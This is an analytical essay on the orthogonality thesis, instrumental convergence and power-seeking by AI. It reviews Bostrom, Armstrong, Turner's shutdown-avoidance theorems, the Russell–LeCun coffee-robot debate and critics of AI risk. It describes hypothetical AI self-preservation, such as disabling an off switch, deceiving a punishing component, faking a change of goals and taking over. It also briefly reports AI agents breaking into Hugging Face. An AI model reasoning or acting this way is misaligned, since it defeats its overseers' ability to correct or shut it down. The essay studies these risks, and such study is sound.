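Bostrom's first reason for believing that capability and goals are separable is that we have met only one small group of minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us, but their brains were nearly identical compared with all the minds there could be. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, who remembered pulp magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had assumed that an insect would find her attractive. A real alien would at least have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its offspring. An AI needn't care about any of these, and Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. These examples help correct the habit of picturing a machine as a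 strange sort of person, but being able to conceive of such an agent is weak evidence that anyone could build it.

Bostrom also draws on Hume's theory that belief alone can't motivate. If Hume was right, then even if high intelligence brings certain beliefs, those beliefs can't produce good motives by themselves. But many philosophers reject Hume's theory, so Bostrom looks for ways the thesis could be true without it. An agent's existing desires might be strong enough to override any motives its new beliefs bring. A mind might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that would bring good motives. Or someone might build a system so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires but still pursues a goal effectively.

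Bostrom allows that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them. Even then, he suggests, a machine could be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. Moral realists have since questioned whether that faculty can be separated so neatly from the rest of intelligence.

### What someone who denies the thesis has to believe

Bostrom had argued mainly that nothing in philosophy rules the thesis out. His colleague Stuart Armstrong tried to show from computer science that such agents could exist. In a LessWrong draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he said he was writing against the instinct that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality by itself. He wanted people who believed this to give positive arguments for it.

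In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the published version, Armstrong begins by admitting that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He identifies an agent's goals by its behaviour, so if an agent starts from very different situations and still ends up making ice cream, he counts ice cream among its goals.

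His clearest case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter. It chooses its actions like this:

1. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one, so simple explanations count for more.
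3. For each course of action, it multiplies the reward that each program predicts by the program's weight, and adds up the results.
4. It takes the next action in the course with the highest total, observes what happens and starts again.

AIXI receives its reward as a number along with its other observations. It follows the same steps whatever the reward is for, so an engineer who wanted it to make paperclips would connect the reward to a device that counts them. No other agent that maximises a reward signal can outperform AIXI by more than a fixed margin, which doesn't affect Armstrong's argument. No real computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Computable approximations exist, but they need enormous amounts of computing power.

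Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on an explanatory website where Yudkowsky presented his ideas about AI, points out another limitation of AIXI as an example: designs of this type can have goals only about their own sensory data. If its reward came from a paperclip counter, AIXI would try to raise the count, and it would tamper with the counter if that raised the count more than making paperclips did. It would be hard to change the design so that it had goals about objects in the world. AIXI thus shows that an ideal planner will pursue any reward signal, which is a somewhat weaker claim than that it will pursue any goal.

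Armstrong next asks whether such agents could exist with the resources our universe allows. He imagines giving an AIXI-like being some goal G and asking it to design the most effective real-world agent for achieving G. It doesn't matter that this designer is impossible, because the agent could exist as long as a suitable design for it does.

Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that, for some goal G, no efficient agent with that goal is possible in our world. A human society with every resource and a strong incentive could then spend a million years trying to design one and would always fail. The society couldn't pursue G effectively itself either, since a society can count as an agent. Neither evolution nor reinforcement learning could produce such an agent. Armstrong finds all of this extraordinarily hard to believe.

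He concedes that these claims all derive from the first, so the list vividly shows what denial would entail but adds no separate evidence. The imaginary designer adds little evidence either. If no highly intelligent agent could have goal G, the designer would build the best possible agent with that goal, which might be mediocre. The example of a society is more persuasive. People have organised themselves around many strange and terrible ends, and it is hard to believe that a society under threat of destruction couldn't make paperclips competently.

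But the members of that society would make paperclips to stay alive, so paperclips would be an instrumental goal for each of them. Armstrong answers by putting the threatened worker and the source of the threat inside one machine. A simple component measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system when progress is poor, so the machine as a whole pursues G with all the worker's intelligence. This seems plausible for a worker of roughly human ability, but a much more intelligent one would have good reason to disable or deceive the component that punishes it. Armstrong accepts that a related scheme, in which a committee of human-level AIs supervises a superintelligence, fails if the superintelligence can trick any committee.

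Armstrong separates two ways the orthogonality thesis could fail for superhuman machines. There might be large categories of goals that no superintelligence built by humans could have, or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a few goals. People who expect AI to become moral usually mean the second, which Armstrong thinks is very unlikely. Designers who wanted a machine to pursue a particular goal would try to prevent any drift away from it. So would the machine at every stage of its own improvement, because losing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Anyone confident that all superintelligences will converge has to believe that every such effort would fail.

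His other argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about what would happen. Anyone who had one could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then take the one that best served G. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G, so if the thesis is false, nobody can build an oracle. This argument assumes that a system can predict well without having any particular goal, which is close to the point in dispute. Still, opponents would have to explain why a machine that predicts very well for a well-meaning user would predict less well for someone else.

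### The paperclip planner

A small planning program is a simple example of separating capability from goals. It can take one of three actions, and it predicts how many paperclips each will produce and how many people each will help.

| Action | Paperclips | People helped | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The planner predicts the outcome of each action, calculates a score for it and takes the action with the highest score. It picks A if the score is the number of paperclips, B if it is the number of people helped, and C if it is the sum of the two. The predictions and the search are the same in all three cases, and only the line of code that calculates the score is different.

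So for a machine with this structure, the goal is independent of the ability to predict and search. Arbital explains that argument wouldn't change the planner's choice, because the planner only calculates facts, namely how many paperclips each action would produce and which action would produce the most, and then acts on the result. It has no belief that paperclips are better than people for an argument to correct.

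Arbital grants that one popular argument, which says only that the space of possible minds is enormous, proves very little, because it would work about equally well to show that some brilliant minds think 2 + 2 = 5. The planner is better evidence because it can prefer action A while all its predictions are right. If it added wrongly, its predictions would be wrong and its plans would fail.

The example simplifies the problem in two ways, though. It takes for granted a definition of "people helped" that a machine can score, which is much harder to write than a definition of a paperclip. The planner also starts with a full set of predictions, without having to learn them. A system with limited resources will mostly learn to predict whatever affects its score. After years of scoring only paperclips, it might be bad at predicting what helps people, and changing the score would then not be enough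 to make it good at helping them.

A trained neural network has no such line to replace, because no separate component holds its goal. To change what it pursues, developers have to train it again with different rewards, which may also change what it can do. Armstrong called the thesis trivially true for an AI with a utility function that its programmers supply, and treated neural networks, evolved programs and humans as the harder cases. He meant most of his other arguments, including the one about the threatened worker, to cover these cases.

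### Three versions of the thesis

The weak version of the thesis is that minds can exist with nearly any combination of intelligence and goals. The examples of idealised agents and the paperclip planner support this version well.

The strong version is that having a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. Arbital gives the example of aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no trouble working out how to make a great many, and they would still remember to eat. According to the strong version, a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as people who wanted the money. The strong version would be false if the machine had to avoid noticing how pointless paperclips are, because the people would not have that blind spot.

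A lack of curiosity might also be a handicap. A mind that cared only about paperclips might never bother with electromagnetism, and so lose to minds that enjoyed physics. Arbital replies that if we can see that physics would eventually lead to more paperclips, an intelligent paperclip maker can see it too. That is a good reply for an agent that already knows which research will be useful, but real learners often don't. A taste for exploring may substitute for the foresight they lack while using little computation. A machine with limited computing power might therefore do better if it valued some knowledge for its own sake.

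In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high. To check whether they meant the same thing, Yudkowsky asked if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano thought that 99% confidence was too high even if the maximiser had to be only 50% as efficient, though he considered that weaker version very likely. He also thought that most of the plausible ways for the thesis to be false would be bad news. He suggested that systems that simply wanted to reproduce and expand their influence might have a basic advantage over all others, and he found it much easier to imagine the thesis failing for human values than for paperclips. Critics who hope that intelligence favours some goals usually assume that it would favour kind ones, which would still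 have to be shown.

The practical version is that training could easily produce any pairing of intelligence and goal. Because this is a claim about the machines that companies are likely to build, no argument about possible minds can establish it. A well-known complaint is that the thesis's defenders prove the weak version and then use the practical one.

The name makes this easy to do, because to many people "orthogonal" suggests "uncorrelated", so that knowing how intelligent a machine is would tell us nothing about its goals. If only one possible goal in a million were compatible with human survival, and training picked goals at random, the chance of a safe one would be one in a million. But random selection isn't part of the weak version, and developers don't work that way. They try to give a machine particular goals, and the danger depends on how far the result is from what they intended.

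The claims in Armstrong and Arbital are more careful than those of many people who cite them. Armstrong expects real designers to aim for a narrow range of possible goals, and treats the thesis mainly as a warning to them that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals. In Arbital's account, the case for working on AI safety rests on a further claim, that the methods available to humans could produce both machines that share our values and machines that don't. This claim is practical but modest, since it doesn't require every goal to be equally easy to produce. The complaint is fair against anyone who concludes "we should expect bad goals" from "intelligence doesn't guarantee good ones" without discussing how the machine was made.

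### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Arbital gives another reason to think a very intelligent machine would keep a worthless goal. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would foresee the murders and judge them by his current values. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would refuse to turn itself into a philanthropist, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

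*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes cases where an agent would take the pill. Suppose a machine wants Alice's cooperation and promises her a reward. Once she has cooperated, it gains nothing by keeping its promise. Alice foresees this and refuses. If the machine could visibly rewrite itself so that it hated breaking promises, she would cooperate, and the machine would do better even by its old goal's standard. For this to work, the machine has to care how others treat it, and they have to be able to see at least part of its goal.

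The paper opens with a story about a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are likely to switch it off. The maximiser rewrites itself to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips. It later extends its concern to humanity, and no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

How much an agent would change its goal depends on the other agents around it. An agent far more powerful than any other has no reason to change its goal. One facing a few others of comparable power will probably make some changes. In ruthless competition, where doing slightly worse than its rivals would destroy it, an agent would have to give up nearly all of its original goal. On this view, agents in such conditions might all converge on almost the same utility function, one suited to survival.

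They call this a violation of the orthogonality thesis because the changes an agent makes would depend on how intelligent it is. But they accept that their examples refute only the claim that any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in every environment, not the claim that each pairing is possible in some environment. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible, so it survives. He had himself listed cases where an agent would change its goals, including to make its promises credible. The paper does count against the cruder view that an agent's goal stays fixed as its intelligence rises.

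It also gives little support to the hope that intelligence leads to morality. The agent in the story comes to care about people because they could have switched it off, and Miller and colleagues point out that it would do even better if it could fake the change. Its programmers would need to inspect its goal to be sure the change was real, which would be very difficult with a trained network that has no separate record of its goal.

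### Instrumental convergence

Bostrom thought there were several ways to predict what a machine would do, even if it could have almost any final goal. We might know what its designers intended and trust their competence, or know that someone had copied the machine from a human brain. If we knew neither, we could ask what would be useful for almost any goal.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had developed this last idea in 2008. He argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". An intelligent machine would usually try to survive, improve itself and preserve its goals, whatever they were. He noted exceptions, such as an agent that gives itself a desire for costly revenge to deter attackers.

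Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People in modern societies have good reasons to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis is that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's cognition, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

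The instrumental goals Bostrom describes, such as survival and greater intelligence, each have exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Bostrom considers keeping the goal more fundamental than survival for such agents. Greater intelligence also isn't always worth the resources it takes. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

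Resources matter most to the risk argument, and even a modest goal can give an agent a reason to acquire them. Suppose an agent has to make exactly 32 paperclips, scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, and is 99.9% sure it has succeeded. Its expected score is 0.999. Another inspection would let it correct any mistake and raise that to 0.9999. The gain is only 0.0009, but if inspections carry no penalty and nothing else would raise the score more, the agent will inspect again. It will also gather resources for further inspections. The example depends heavily on there being no penalty. If each inspection lowered the agent's score by even 0.001, it would stop.

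Bostrom's most dramatic predictions concern a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals that can decide what happens to the whole world. With advanced enough technology, it could gradually colonise much of the observable universe by launching a single probe that built copies of itself. Because this would take so few resources, even an agent that cared only about its home planet could benefit, using the extra material for defences and for computers to improve its plans. An agent without such technology, or with rivals of similar power, might not gain enough from expansion to justify the resources it would use. Bostrom admits that nobody fully understands how the argument applies to superintelligences that have to take one another into account.

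Researchers later tried to formalize the link between goals and power mathematically, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much wider audience. The argument's most worrying consequence had already appeared in the 2012 paper. An agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi might help people for years because their cooperation gets it more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from destroying them, it would turn on them at once, without any change in its goal.

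## Do risk thinkers read domination into machines? The dispute from 2015

If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a machine could try to take control without any wish to rule. Many critics suspect that people who believe this still model the machine on something human. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks they picture a dominant male primate, and the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks they picture a company. The anarchist writer William Gillis worries that people who expect a tyrannical machine will build tyrannical institutions to control it.

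### Evolution and the urge to dominate

Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributed history's despots and serial killers to natural selection, which gave one species of primate brain circuits that respond to testosterone. He found it telling that many people who fear AI never imagine it developing "along female lines", fully able to solve problems but with no desire to kill innocents or dominate civilisation.

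In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, set out the argument in more biological detail in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do, though both help animals survive. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our ancestors gain social dominance and so reproduce. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence. They added that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

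In his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker objected to the popular inference from our power over less intelligent animals to a machine's power over us, because it confuses intelligence with motivation. He is right that this is a mistake. Humans killed animals because they wanted meat, land or safety, and their intelligence only made them better at killing. Anyone who relies on the comparison therefore has to explain what the machine would want.

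None of these critics rejects the orthogonality thesis. Pinker calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence itself", and Zador and LeCun say that intelligence supplies only the means to a goal. *The selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a very intelligent machine might have no aims at all and do nothing. But if intelligence doesn't make a machine want to dominate, it doesn't make it kind either, so the critics have to rely on people to choose harmless goals and build in safeguards. Pinker thought that engineers would do this routinely, as they do with table saws and food processors.

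The evolutionary argument also depends on AI systems staying outside natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that they will be subject to it, and will acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources as animals did. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) describes a paper in which the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich rejected his argument. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats the machine's evolutionary history as the crucial question, and warns against projecting "our own Darwinian demons" onto a machine that has none.

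When people domesticated wolves into dogs, they decided which animals to breed and favoured the tame ones. Companies likewise decide which AI models to copy, and few customers want a disobedient one. The comparison would be much less reassuring if AI systems began copying themselves without anyone's approval, or if companies kept selecting models that merely looked obedient.

### Companies as the model for the machine

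Elon Musk illustrated the danger of AI with a machine that picks strawberries. As it redesigns itself to pick more, it might destroy civilisation and cover the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, thought this machine behaves as every technology start-up would like to, growing exponentially and destroying its competitors until it has a monopoly. In his view, Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

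Chiang thought the fears of AI were sincere and showed only that technologists couldn't conceive of moderation as a virtue. He doubted the theory that technology companies spread these fears to distract people from the companies' own conduct, because Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, who would have gained from such a distraction, was rather complacent about AI.

Chiang's most interesting argument is that the machines in doomsday stories lack what psychologists call insight, the ability to recognise one's own condition. They solve problems no human can, yet they never step back and ask whether their plan is a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Chiang found this odd until he realised that companies behave the same way. The people who run a company are capable of insight, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it persuaded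 people with bad credit to take out car loans.

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, a prominent rationalist blogger, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) on Slate Star Codex. He hesitates to conclude that even a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a woman say that her husband hates their children, decide that she must unconsciously hate them, and are then shocked to learn that the husband abuses them. He also thinks that anyone can produce such resemblances on demand. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, for example, but that isn't evidence that people will never build one.

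Alexander had a better answer to the point about insight. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, because its employees know it, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Companies are therefore real examples of agents that understand what people value but pursue something else, a possibility that critics of AI risk often find incredible. A strawberry machine could also examine its plan, but if it cared only about strawberries, it would find the plan excellent.

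He also disputed the history, saying that the theory came from Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time, and that academics such as Stephen Hawking supported it before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up. The correction is fair, although the movement around Yudkowsky became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area, among the people Chiang was describing.

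Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point of the essay. They read Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI, a claim that doesn't imply AI is safe. One added that the companies most likely to build a very powerful AI are the ones that put money first, so the two dangers may be the same.

Chiang's one direct argument against the risk is that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could equally well picture a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems too abstract for humans to understand. A reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to assume most of them are safe. Another said that if he cared only about proving theorems and had enough power, he would turn other people's atoms into extra brain for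 himself.

### The coffee robot

LeCun shared *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article he wrote with Zador, on Facebook, and several well-known AI researchers argued with them in the comments. The article did not mention instrumental goals, and one commenter asked why LeCun never addressed them. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

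Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a deliberately simple example. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of an interruption is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so the best plan is to press. Russell stressed that the robot needs "no hatred, no desire for power, no built-in emotions" to reach this plan.

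LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it applied only in a fantasy world, where people were clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it "moronic objectives with no safeguards". Once the robot had delivered the coffee, it would have no more reason to protect itself. Its designers could include a term in its objective to discourage harm, and add others when they saw unexpected bad behaviour. If all this failed, they could attack the machine physically or build a second one designed to defeat it. Zador doubted that attacking the human was the robot's best plan. Other people might retaliate, and a robot so powerful that it needn't fear them could put a force field around its off switch instead.

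Small changes to the numbers support them. If the robot loses 0.02 for harming the human, pressing the button is worth 0.98. If pressing it leads to a 5% chance that other people stop the robot, pressing it is worth 0.95. In both cases the robot does better by accepting the risk the human poses. Russell answered that he had described one particular problem and solved it correctly. He added that he wanted to avoid, among other things, a robot that prevented anyone from ever switching it off.

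The example shows that a machine could protect itself without having a survival instinct. It doesn't show that a robot would attack anyone in a realistic setting, because that depends on the robot's other goals and on the risks of an attack. The participants therefore moved on to whether designers would get those other goals right.

LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using the time people spent in its app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary engineering, noticing bad side effects and correcting them. Russell thought it proved his case, because Facebook's platform wasn't especially intelligent but was in contact with billions of people for hours every day, and the company had still given it the wrong objective.

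LeCun also claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample. Nobody created fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity, he argued, but they maximised a fixed objective, foresaw global warming decades ahead and outmanoeuvred everyone who tried to stop them. Russell shares Chiang's view that companies behave like badly designed AI, and takes it as evidence that the danger from AI is real.

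Yoshua Bengio, a leading neural network researcher, tried to summarise the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of faulty goals, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk to humanity's existence. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, so Russell's position is reasonable even on this optimistic estimate. Bengio also worried that someone would release a dangerous AI out of greed, whatever safeguards others had devised.

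In one reply, LeCun said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, because developers trained each one in advance and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective. That reply is now out of date, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were finding new ways to reach a goal as they went along.

Pinker made a similar argument to LeCun's in a 2019 essay. He considered the fear that a machine would follow its instructions too literally, for example by flooding a town to maintain the water level behind a dam. He called such stories self-refuting because they assume designers who can build an omnipotent machine but forget to test it, and a machine that can rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argued that the ability to find an action that best satisfies conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so engineers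 could hardly forget to install it. That holds for goals the machine already has, but being good at balancing the water level against the electricity supply doesn't give a machine the goal of protecting the town.

Pinker's question about why nobody imagines AI along female lines has a fairly simple answer in Omohundro's terms. Omohundro, who like Pinker contributed to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), had argued that nearly any goal gives a machine a use for resources. Sex and hormones affect how animals compete, but both sexes have some use for resources. A male may want territory because it helps him attract mates, but a female can use it to feed her young. Most animals, though, eventually have enough food or space and gain little from more. A machine whose goals had similar limits would have much less reason to compete with people, so it matters a great deal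 whether designers can build such limits in.

### How many goals favour staying switched on

Alexander Turner, then a researcher at Oregon State University, thought that both sides in the Facebook debate had sometimes made good points but had failed to identify what they disagreed about. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, he says they should have discussed how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that a machine will learn to seek power. He had been trying to answer the first question mathematically.

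In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues used the Markov decision process, a standard model from reinforcement learning. It consists of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule that selects an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward in the long run. They proved that in many environments where someone can switch the agent off, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means staying on.

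Suppose that a machine must end up in one of four states and remain there. In one it is switched off, and in the others it is running a shop, a farm or a laboratory. Each state gets a reward from an independent random draw over the same range. All four are equally likely to have the highest reward, so the machine should stay on in three cases out of four. If there are 100 end states and only one of them is "off", it should stay on in 99 cases out of 100. The machine has to be on for nearly all the outcomes it might prefer, even though it attaches no special value to survival.

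The result doesn't depend on any particular range of rewards. Four different numbers, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be distributed among the four states in 24 ways. "Off" receives the 4 in six of these, and another state receives it in the other 18. Any other four different numbers would give the same split. The theorem relies on this kind of symmetry. Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally, and more rearrangements favour the larger group of states.

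The argument about end states applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. Such an agent will pass through any number of bad states to reach a good one where it can remain. A machine that gave most weight to reward in the next few minutes might behave differently.

Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), responds to the charge of projection. He writes that power-seeking tendencies "arise not from anthropomorphism" but from symmetries in the environment. By power he means roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, so a person in physical restraints has little of it. His proof does not refer to hormones, ambition or companies. He makes no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

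### Trained goals are not random draws

The theorem counts reward functions, but developers don't choose one at random. They try to make a machine helpful and willing to stop when told to. If they succeeded completely, the machine would prefer to shut down on request, even if 99 out of 100 possible machines would prefer to stay on.

Partial success is harder to assess. Suppose that training fixes the value of shutting down on request at 0.95 and leaves every other value as a random draw between 0 and 1. With three alternatives, shutting down is still the best choice about 86% of the time (0.95³). With 99 alternatives, it is best less than 1% of the time (0.95⁹⁹), because at least one of them almost always scores higher. So a strong preference for obedience may not be enough. Developers would have to make obedience outweigh everything else, or ensure that no alternative is very attractive.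 But the calculation treats the other 99 values as random, and the objection is that real training would shape those too.

Thorstad argues that the mistakes training makes tend to be small. A machine that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To want a catastrophe, a machine would have to care far too little about people losing control of their lives, or care about something else so much that it outweighed their loss. Real examples of training gone wrong look nothing like this. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

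The key collector's mistake left it quite close to its intended task, as Thorstad would expect. But it operated in a simple game where it couldn't harm people, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how a machine with many more options would act with a comparable mistake.

Turner himself came to doubt that the theorem was relevant to trained systems. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he still cited it as a reason why maximising an objective seemed "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from an AI. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Turner's own argument against applying the theorem to such systems, which is that trained policies don't optimise reward. A dog that learns to fetch for biscuits might later fetch because it enjoys fetching, and the same could be true of a network. In that case, we can't infer what the network will do from a proof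 about what would earn the most reward.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a follow-up paper by Turner and Tadepalli, concedes in its abstract that trained agents need not come close to maximising reward. Turner and Tadepalli therefore looked for a condition that doesn't require optimal behaviour, and chose retargetability. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing one of its settings redirects its behaviour towards a different outcome. If most of the outcomes it could aim for require it to stay on, most of the settings will make it stay on. This result covers many more kinds of agent, but it is still a claim about most settings, and training doesn't pick a setting at random either.

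Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to include the effect of training. According to *The Veto Variable*, they considered only the goals that an agent's training would allow, and argued that an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to what critics were asking for, but the conclusion still depends on how training selects among those goals. A training process strongly biased towards obedience could reverse that conclusion.

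### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

A machine can prefer to stay on without aiming to rule anyone. Suppose the machine controls the world in one of the 100 end states. If rewards are random, that state is the best one in 1 case out of 100, as often as being switched off is. In the other 98 cases, the machine prefers to stay on to do something else.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studied agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that rationality biases such agents, for example towards choices that leave them more choices later, but these biases are far from guarantees. He thought this was at best weak support for the prediction that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

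Defenders of the risk argument reply that control is useful mainly as a route to other things. Suppose people would let the machine reach ten of the 100 states and block the other 90. If rewards are assigned at random, the state with the highest reward will be a blocked one 90% of the time. In all those cases, the machine would have a reason to overpower people if it could do so without loss or risk.

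Any risk of failure weakens this reason considerably. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best of the ten permitted states is worth about 0.91 on average, and the best of all 100 about 0.99. If a failed attempt leaves the machine with nothing, it gains on average only if it succeeds more than about 92% of the time. A machine that can already get most of the available reward has little to gain from a fight. The example is artificial, but it shows how much Zador's point about retaliation matters.

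Tarsney (2025) takes a similar position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a television station is more useful than a laboratory for changing people's opinions, but less useful for curing a disease. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

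### Whether one mind could rule everything

Bostrom calls an agent with absolute power a singleton. Palladium's 2023 essay *God Hates Singletons* opens with a 2019 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had limited his investors' profits because OpenAI might one day own "the light cone of all future value". The light cone is everything that a signal from here could ever reach. The essay interprets the remark as a sincere statement of a belief common among people who work on AI alignment, that a single coherent agent may one day impose its goals on everything.

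The author thinks that no such agent is possible, because every mind and every state is divided. An agent large enough to rule the world would need specialised parts, as a government needs an army, intelligence agencies and industries. These parts would compete for resources even if they agreed about ultimate values, and without an outside enemy they would have little reason to stay united. The agent's goals would also become unstable, because as it transformed the world, the meaning of whatever it valued would become unclear. Americans in the 18th century had a clear idea of liberty, but the society they built has changed so much that people now disagree about what liberty means.

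MIRI had hoped to design agents that could provably keep their goals and cooperate with copies of themselves. According to the essay, this effort failed partly because of results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a consistent formal system can prove about itself. The author admits the theorems are only "suggestive" here. People can't prove they will keep their values either, yet some pursue the same goal for decades.

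The essay makes a fairly good case against a permanent ruler, but does much less to show that people would be safe. European empires conquered much of the world despite constant wars with one another and rivalries at home. The author himself expects machine intelligence to create a new ecosystem under "the law of the jungle", one that may be incompatible with natural humanity. He hopes that the process that produced us is good and that the future will inherit whatever is valuable in us. Readers who don't share this faith have no reason to fear such an ecosystem less than a singleton.

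### Control as a danger in itself

Gillis made his criticism in a 2019 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his site Human Iterations. He admires Bostrom and takes the danger from AI seriously, but objects to treating it as a problem of control. He compares a more intelligent mind created by people to a child who will outgrow its parents. Gillis thinks societies have usually disciplined such children until obedience becomes part of their character, and he sees the same instinct in discussions of how to control AI.

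He also argued on practical grounds that "the means to enslave an AI are inevitably means to enslave humans". People who fear that a captive AI will talk its guards into releasing it could make the guards incapable of changing their minds, and appoint more such guards to watch anyone who might sympathise with the AI. If they fear that somebody will build a dangerous AI in secret, they could watch everyone, and Bostrom had since published a paper making a case for stronger state powers to restrain dangerous technology. Gillis thought that a worldwide surveillance state might be worse than a conscious AI dictator, because the dictator would at least have a life of its own to expand, while a bureaucracy could crush people for ever without benefiting anyone inside it.

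Gillis also rejects the orthogonality thesis. He argues that a mind capable of great science must be able to survive radical changes in its picture of the world. Each change forces it to work out again what its goals refer to, so it can't keep its values separate from its knowledge. He expects such a mind to have loose, changeable values, and its instrumental goals to become final ones more easily than Bostrom allows.

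That last point doesn't help his case much. Survival and resources are the instrumental goals that worry Bostrom most. A machine that began pursuing resources for some harmless purpose, and came to pursue them for their own sake, would become more dangerous. Gillis thinks people's desire for control changes in much the same way, from a means into an end.

### The Gardener

In his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander described a danger that comes from competition and requires no tyrant. Whenever competitors can gain power by sacrificing something they value, those who do tend to win. Over time, competition could destroy everything people care about, even though nobody wants this. The only way out Alexander saw was to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he regarded superintelligence as a means of doing it.

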